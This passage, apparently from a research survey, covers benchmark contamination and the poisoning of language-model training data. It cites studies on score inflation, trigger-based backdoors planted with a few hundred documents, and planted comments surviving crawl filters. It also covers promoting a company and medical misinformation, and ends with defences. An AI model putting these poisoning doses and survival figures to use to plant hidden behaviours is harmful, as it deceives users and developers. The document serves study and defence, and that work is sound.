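Here *C* is the computation used in training, *C*₀ and *α* are fitted constants, and *E* is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. The fitted floor was 3.594 for clean text and 0.035 for text with 316 replicas. Almost all the models trained with one replica had a loss below the floor for clean text. If the scaling law holds indefinitely, one replica lowered the loss more than any amount of training on clean text could.

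The researchers measured the drop in loss directly but extrapolated the floor. They fitted the curve, which has three unknowns, to five model sizes with one training run each. The largest model used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. A loss of 3.594 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely tokens. A model that could solve the problems would predict the solutions much better than that, so the true floor for clean text is probably lower.

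Memorising particular problems may also not explain the whole drop. One replica contains 5,000 examples of MATH's format and notation, which the model can learn from too. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 replicas, so similar text helps even without a leak. Pretraining with one copy of the training problems instead of the test problems would show how much of the drop comes from familiarity with this kind of text.

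### From replicas to token shares

If a test set has *T* tokens and a corpus of *D* tokens contains *R* replicas of it, the replicas' share of the corpus is

*RT*/*D*.

The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, which gives the following shares.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | 1 replica | 10 replicas | 100 replicas |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 0.21% | 2.1% | 21% |
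| 93 million | 1.86 billion | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 344 million | 6.88 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The highest dose, 3,162 replicas, fits only into the largest model's training data, where it takes up 64% of the tokens.

Even one replica produces a contamination rate far above those in real crawls. Gowtham and colleagues found 517 test items in about 60 billion tokens. If each item had 100 tokens, test items would make up less than one token per million. One replica of MATH produces a rate about 240 times as high for the largest model and 2,400 times as high for the smallest.

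Matching the token share doesn't make the experiment comparable to a real training run. In a run of 6 trillion tokens, reaching a share of 0.02% would take about 870 replicas. A large model that saw every problem 870 times would probably memorise far more than a small model that saw each problem once. The experiment therefore shows how loss and accuracy respond to repetition, but doesn't provide a safe number of replicas or a safe token share for a real corpus.

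### Smaller doses and larger models

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested smaller doses with a mix of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They inserted different groups of questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random positions and held back 10,000 others for comparison. They had first removed near-duplicates so that a leaked question wouldn't give away the answer to a held-back one. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

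| Model parameters | Accuracy on held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

The largest model trained on about 13 times as many tokens as the smallest, so four copies of a question made up a much smaller share of its data. Yet its gain from those copies was nearly three times as large. When models and datasets grow together, the number of copies predicts the effect better than the token share does. At 144 copies, the gain shrinks with model size only because every model answers about 95% of those questions correctly.

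A single copy of a benchmark question has a small effect that is hard to measure. In preliminary runs, Bordt and colleagues often found differences of one or two points, which were within the margin of error. From the result for four copies, they estimate that one copy could add as much as 3 points at 20 tokens per parameter. Ten thousand questions, each included once, would make up about 0.003% of the training tokens for the 774-million-parameter model.

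### Forgetting

The effect shrinks if a model of the same size trains on more text. When Bordt and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model on 300 tokens per parameter instead of 20, even 12 copies of a leaked item made no measurable difference to scores.

To see how the effect fades, researchers inserted all the copies of the benchmark questions during one early stretch of training and then continued with new text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, accuracy was still higher for every number of copies tested. After 12.5 billion, no difference in accuracy remained, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. When the model instead kept training on the same 100 million tokens, some of the effect persisted, so forgetting seems to require new text.

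Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at each training step. If the learning rate at step *i* is *γ*ᵢ and the weight decay is *λ*, an earlier update keeps only a fraction

∏(1 − *γ*ᵢ*λ*)

of its original size, where the product runs over all later steps. Raising the weight decay made the small model forget faster, and in every test it forgot faster than this formula predicts. By the same formula, updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training and the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's had almost disappeared by the end. This is indirect evidence, because early examples also influence what a model learns later.

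In a direct test on OLMo-7B, adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points. OLMo-7B needed roughly six times as many tokens to forget as the 1-billion-parameter version, in line with the difference in size.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, or 140 tokens per parameter. Inserting copies of benchmark items throughout training raised accuracy by about 1 point at 4 repetitions and 19 points at 144. The similar-sized model in the earlier study, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, gained 16 and 43 points, respectively. Longer training probably explains much of the difference, although the models and question formats also differed.

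For questions inserted only early in training, most of the effect again disappeared, but a statistically significant part remained for questions repeated 144 times. Models may not entirely forget questions they have seen this often. But part of the effect also remained at 4 repetitions and not at 12 or 36, a pattern that the number of repetitions is unlikely to explain. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, which could also account for some of the remaining effect at 144.

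### Leaked translations

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 325 billion tokens. They inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation test sets into the training data and measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. When a sentence and its translation appeared together, the 8-billion-parameter model gained up to 30 points and the smaller one about 9. Copies of only the source sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects.

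To check whether the models had become better at translation, the researchers also tested them on newer test sets that they hadn't leaked. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked sets than on the newer ones, so most of the gain on the leaked sets didn't reflect better translation.

The gain was on average 2.5 times as large for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the smaller one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because both models trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one had eight times as many training tokens per parameter. Judging by the results of Bordt and colleagues, that should weaken the effect of a leak.

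The gain also depended on when the copies appeared in training. For German to English, 100 copies inserted early produced a spike of about 70 BLEU points, which fell to about 40 after some 100,000 further training steps. Copies spread evenly through training left the largest gain at the end. Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern. This is a concern for real corpora because developers usually shuffle the data, which spreads the copies out.

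Leaked items also have little effect unless the model has other training data in the language. For three languages that were almost absent from the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's BLEU scores stayed below 2 even with 100 copies of the leaked items. Each condition in the study had only one training run, so the general patterns are more reliable than the figures for individual languages.

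### Comparing flagged and clean questions

Training a large model twice, with and without the leaked questions, is usually too expensive. A common substitute is to compare an existing model's scores on questions that a corpus search flagged and on the rest. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define the estimated performance gain as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean questions. If a share *c* of the questions is flagged, and the model's accuracy is *a*₁ on those and *a*₀ on the others, the estimated gain is

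*c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

Contamination raised the largest Llama 1 model's scores by an estimated 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 on HumanEval. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a later family, uses the same estimation method and reports large gains on PIQA and HellaSwag but virtually none on Natural Questions, even though 52% of that benchmark was flagged as contaminated.

This method's weakness is that flagged questions may simply be easier. A question about a famous event shares phrases with many web pages, and a model can learn the answer from those pages without ever seeing the question. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. They choose the matching threshold separately for each model and benchmark, favouring thresholds that produce a large and statistically clear gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. For Llama 1 on MMLU, they chose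 a threshold of about 8% of a question's tokens, so a matching eight-token phrase is enough to flag a 100-token question. Much of the largest model's estimated gain of at least 10 points may therefore come from easier questions.

One remedy is to match the questions by difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes doing this with a panel of reference models that can't have seen the benchmark. A question's difficulty score is the share of these models that answer it correctly. The auditor then resamples the two groups until they have the same mix of difficulties. But such models can be hard to find. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined one collection of 12 models and found that 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be certainly clean.

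Xiao and Cheng instead compare a model's accuracy on each original question with its accuracy on a paraphrase. This avoids comparing different questions, but rewording can change a question's difficulty. Paraphrasing HellaSwag lowered the accuracy of uncontaminated models by about 21 points. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract a Llama 2 base model's accuracy gap on the same questions from the tested model's gap.

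In a check on fine-tuned models, the method gave gains of 6 to 23 points for models trained on leaked test questions in their original wording, and −1 point for models trained only on the legitimate training set. It missed models trained on paraphrases of the test questions, because those models scored higher on the paraphrases than on the originals.

Among 47 public models, the median gain was zero, and 95% of the estimates were below 3.5 points. Ranking the models by their scores on the paraphrases gave almost the same order. This is good evidence that leaks rarely favoured one of these models much more than another. It is weaker evidence about inflation that they all share, because Llama 2 may also have been trained on some of the questions, as the audit mentioned in the first section suggests.

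### From an audit to a score

*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits a 1-billion-parameter model by searching its training data for runs of 13 tokens from DROP, the reading-comprehension benchmark. A question counted as clean if matching runs covered less than 20% of it. The model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 clean questions, 84.2 on the other 3,632, and 82.3 overall.

1. **Find the flagged share.** It is 3,632 of 9,536 questions, or 38%.
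2. **Subtract the clean score from the flagged score.** The difference is 3.1 points.
3. **Multiply the two.** The estimated inflation is 0.38 × 3.1, or about 1.2 points.
4. **Calculate the sampling error.** The reported test statistics imply that scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 36 points. The standard error of the difference is then 36 × √(1/5,904 + 1/3,632), or 0.76 points. The 95% interval is 1.6 to 4.6 points for the difference and 0.6 to 1.8 points for the inflation.
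5. **Correct for difficulty.** Suppose a clean reference model scores 2 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others. Only 1.1 points of the difference remain, and the estimated inflation falls to 0.4 points. If the reference model's sampling error is similar and independent, the margin of error grows to about 0.8 points, so the true inflation could be zero.

The difficulty correction in this example is invented, because Wang and colleagues don't report scores for a clean reference model. The interval may also be too narrow, since DROP has several questions about each passage and a match on one passage can flag them all. The researchers found no significant effect when they required matching runs of 20 tokens instead of 13.

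The search's own errors can bias the estimate downwards. Let *d* be the difference in scores after correcting for difficulty, *u* the share of flagged questions that really leaked, and *v* the share of unflagged questions that leaked. If a leak raises the score equally in both groups, the inflation is

*d*[*cu* + (1 − *c*)*v*]/(*u* − *v*).

With a perfect search, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0, and the formula reduces to *cd*. If *u* were 90% and *v* were 20%, the uncorrected difference of 3.1 points would imply an inflation of 2.1 points instead of 1.2. Reading a sample of matches gives an estimate of *u*, and seeded copies can help estimate *v*.

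Before a model is trained, there are no scores to compare, and the controlled experiments allow only a rough forecast. Four copies per question added about 16 points at 20 tokens per parameter and 1 point at 140. The model in this example falls between these ratios, at about 60. If 38% of the questions had each leaked four times with their answers, the expected inflation would be between 0.4 and 6 points. The range would be wider if the number of copies were unknown.

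## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Planted text can change a model only if it reaches the training data. People who post text on the web don't control which pages a crawler visits, what the extractor keeps or what the filters remove. Most experiments skip these steps and add the text directly to the training data, so the amounts they report don't show how much someone would have to post.

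### How much reaches the training data

As the first section described, Graf and colleagues put the chance that a comment planted on a random crawled page ends up in a training corpus at about 0.13%. This inclusion probability is a product of three factors:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

The first factor is 3.4%, based on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 snapshot, and the second is 71.9%. The third is 5.5%, the share of pages that passed the filters among those still containing planted text after extraction. Their product is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

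The filters came from the pipeline for the Olmo 3 corpus. The last column shows how many of 1,000 pages with planted text would be left after each filter.

| Filter | Pages it removes | Share that pass | Pages left |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Simple rules | Blocklisted addresses, extreme lengths, many symbols, heavy repetition | 28.8% | 288 |
| Language | Pages that don't appear to be in English | 40.4% | 116 |
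| Quality | Pages with a low score for their topic | 47.1% | 55 |

Deduplication made no difference. Passing the filters seems to have depended much more on the page than on the comment, since pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%. Revising the planted comments with a language model over several rounds didn't noticeably improve their survival.

The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages. The share of training documents could be much larger, because the filters also remove most other pages. If the filters keep pages with comments at the same rate as other pages, the factor *k* from the first section is 1, and an attacker who filled every comment section would reach about 2.4% of training documents (3.4% × 71.9%). Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in a training corpus, but the two figures have different denominators.

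Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Many comment systems require an account. In a related count by the same team, only about 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without one. Counting only those pages would lower the inclusion probability to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would block some of the remaining posts, but the team didn't test this because test posts could have harmed real sites.

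The team also tested whether planted text survives when a language model rewrites the pages before training. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Strings meant to trigger a hidden behaviour survived in 6.7%, and random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore protects much better against planted text that relies on an exact string than against planted opinions.

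### When a fixed number of documents is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models on data that included planted documents. The documents taught the models to write gibberish only when a prompt contained a particular string, called the trigger. A behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor.

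The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations of model size and training length with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, spread randomly through the training data, and repeated each run three times.

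Each model continued 300 texts with and without the trigger. The backdoor counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation by more than 50, which corresponded to visibly garbled text. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. Earlier researchers, including Yiming Zhang and colleagues in a 2024 study, had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

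| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for every model size. Halfway through a run, each model had processed about half of the planted documents, although the largest had processed over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

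One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the ordinary text made little difference to models of the same size. Ordinary text also almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model few examples that contradict the planted behaviour.

The researchers found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. The backdoor took more examples when they were packed into fewer batches, the groups of examples processed between weight updates, so the number of updates that include planted text may also matter.

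Fine-tuning gave similar results. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, Souly and colleagues fitted the success rate with

success = 0.86*n*^(−0.86^*β*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *β* is the number of planted ones. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 planted examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000. Other formulas might fit the same results and give different answers for larger datasets. The training settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of planted examples required from 20 to 90.

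The required number can still depend on the amount of clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to answer in German under a certain condition. With 500 planted examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once batches contained less than one planted example on average. With 1,500, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. One model trained on 15,000 planted examples and no clean data didn't learn the behaviour at all, so a larger planted share isn't always more effective.

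### Later training

Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. After the model had learned the backdoor almost perfectly, Souly and colleagues trained the model on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor's success rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier batches. Because they tested only three mixtures, they couldn't tell why. The extra training was only about 1% of the model's full training run, so more clean training might have removed more of the effect.

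Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked better. The researchers fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired its backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. A developer who doesn't know the planted behaviour may not have suitable examples. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive safety training.

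*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports more persistent effects in models trained to act as agents. When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, the backdoor's success rate was 0.2% immediately after pretraining, 22.5% after instruction tuning and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. Testing only the pretrained model would have missed this backdoor almost completely. At shares of 0.01% and 0.0005%, each tested in a single training run, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage. Both shares are larger than the one that made the 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish, so more complicated behaviours may need more planted text.

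### Whether 250 is enough for current models

The largest model Souly and colleagues tested trained on 260 billion tokens. The *K2-Horizon* family trained on up to 22 trillion, about 85 times as many, so 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000002% of the training data. Nobody has shown that the result holds at that scale.

Souly and colleagues also tested no more than 40 training tokens per parameter, while many current models are trained on hundreds. As the previous section explained, leaked questions had much less effect on models trained on more tokens per parameter. The effect of planted documents may fade less, because all 250 teach the same behaviour and the model keeps encountering new ones throughout training.

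The figure of 250 also depends on the kind of document. Graf and colleagues use it to judge how many comments an attacker would need, but their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. It would take about 8,400 such comments to match the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Documents full of gibberish would contain enough text, but they might not pass a quality filter. Souly and colleagues added theirs after any filtering.

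### Changing what a model prefers

A planted opinion can face more competition than a backdoor does. Suppose a model has read *a* planted statements and *b* statements that contradict them, and gives them all equal weight. The planted view then has a share of

*a*/(*a* + *b*).

The number of contradictory statements, *b*, is close to zero for a backdoor, but for a well-known medical fact it is large and grows with the corpus. If a corpus has 250 planted statements and 1,000 contradictory ones, the planted statements make up 20% of the statements on the topic. In a corpus ten times as large, with 10,000 contradictory statements, the same 250 make up 2.4%. Models don't count statements this simply, but the example shows why some effects could depend on the share of planted statements and others on their number.

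Graf and colleagues trained models on text favouring one company over a competitor, using pairs of car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to statements favouring the promoted company. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning.

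| Model parameters | Before: 0.001% | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

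Across the table, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift before instruction tuning at least as well as the planted share does, up to a ceiling of about 20 points. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as much planted text for the largest model as for the smallest. With a planted share of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. With a share of 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1 points.

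This may be because few ordinary pages compare the two companies directly, so little text contradicts the planted claims. Training models of the same size on the same planted text but different amounts of clean text would distinguish between the two explanations.

Instruction tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining 1 to 3 points in the two largest models could be chance, since each company pair had only 20 test items and the effect no longer rose consistently with the dose. When the planted text had no labels marking questions and answers, the largest model showed no measurable shift after tuning.

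Reaching these doses would also take a lot of posting. If an attacker posted one 50-token comment on every page with a comment section, and the average training document had 1,000 tokens, the planted text would make up about 0.12% of training tokens. At that rate, the attacker would have to comment on most of those pages to reach the highest dose, and on about one in a hundred to reach the lowest.

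### Medical misinformation

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested the effect of planting medical misinformation in training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8% when false medical text made up 0.001% of the data. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. NYU Langone, the research team's health system, reports that the researchers simulated the attack on the Pile.

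That share is about six times as large as the one that gave the 13-billion-parameter model its backdoor. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, that is 10 million tokens, or about 6,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The result shows a very small share can do harm, but it doesn't show whether the same number of documents would have the same effect in a larger corpus. Correct medical information is common on the web, so the share may matter more here than for a backdoor.

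The researchers also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with a precision of 81.3%.

### Damage to a model's general quality

Planted text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage depends on the planted share, *ε*. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with text containing gibberish or sudden changes of language. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed

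Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*,

where *C* and *a* are fitted constants that changed with model size and over the course of training.

The simplest theory predicts that *a* is 2. A small planted share moves the model's weights by an amount proportional to *ε*. The clean loss is at its minimum before the move, where the curve is flat, so it rises in proportion to *ε*². The *q*²*g* formula for machine-written text is an example. But the fitted exponents were often not whole numbers, which this theory can't explain.

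Halder and colleagues therefore analysed a simplified regression model in which rare examples carry much of the information. Training caps the influence of any single example at *τ*. A higher cap preserves more of the information in rare examples but lets planted examples do more harm. The parameter *ν* describes how quickly extreme values become rare, and they are more common when *ν* is lower.

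If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of features that the model has to learn, each feature gets few examples. A single planted one can then badly distort it. The extra error is

*K*₁*τ*^(−*ν*) + *K*₂*ετ*²,

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are constants. The first term is the information lost to the cap and the second is the harm from planted examples. The cap that minimises their sum is proportional to *ε*^(−1/(*ν*+2)), which makes the remaining error proportional to *ε*^(*ν*/(*ν*+2)). With plenty of data for every feature, ordinary examples dilute the planted ones, and the error is instead proportional to *ε*^(2−2/*ν*).

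When *ν* is 2, the exponent is 1/2 if data is scarce and 1 if it is plentiful. Reducing the planted share by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by a factor of 10 with scarce data and 100 with plentiful data. Under the simplest theory, the damage would fall by a factor of 10,000. A measurement in one regime could therefore poorly predict the damage from smaller shares or in larger datasets. Applying these results to real language models also requires assumptions about their training that the researchers haven't established.

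This theory is consistent with a backdoor needing a fixed number of documents, because the two concern different kinds of harm. A model can write gibberish after a trigger and still predict ordinary text well. When Souly and colleagues tested a model with the German backdoor on eight standard benchmarks, it scored within about one percentage point of the clean model on each.

### What rate is tolerable

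The same maximum rate of planted documents can apply to small and large corpora if the effect depends on their share of the corpus, but the tolerable rate falls as the corpus grows if the effect depends on their number. In the invented corpus of one billion documents, 250 planted documents are one in 4 million. In the 3.15 billion web documents of the final Olmo 3 mix, they would be one in 12.6 million, and a random sample would need about 38 million documents for a 95% chance of including at least one.

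Repetition could make the tolerable rate even lower. If every copy counted as much as a new document, 36 planted documents that the Olmo mix repeated seven times would reach 250. Souly and colleagues didn't test repeated copies.

Even a very large sample can't show that a corpus is safe. Finding no planted text in the sample puts an upper limit on the number of planted documents in the corpus only if the person or program checking it would recognise them. The developer would also have to know how many planted documents it takes to change the model. That number is between 100 and 250 for the gibberish backdoor, but it isn't known for most other behaviours and could be higher or lower.

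Developers can reduce the amount of planted text without having to identify it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, filtering them separately, or comparing snapshots to find pages where new comments have appeared. A developer could test such a change by adding harmless comments to a copy of the crawl and counting how many reach the final corpus. In the pipeline Graf and colleagues studied, about 4% of planted comments would get through. If none of 3,000 test comments got through after the change, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.1%. An attacker could still publish planted text on their own site.
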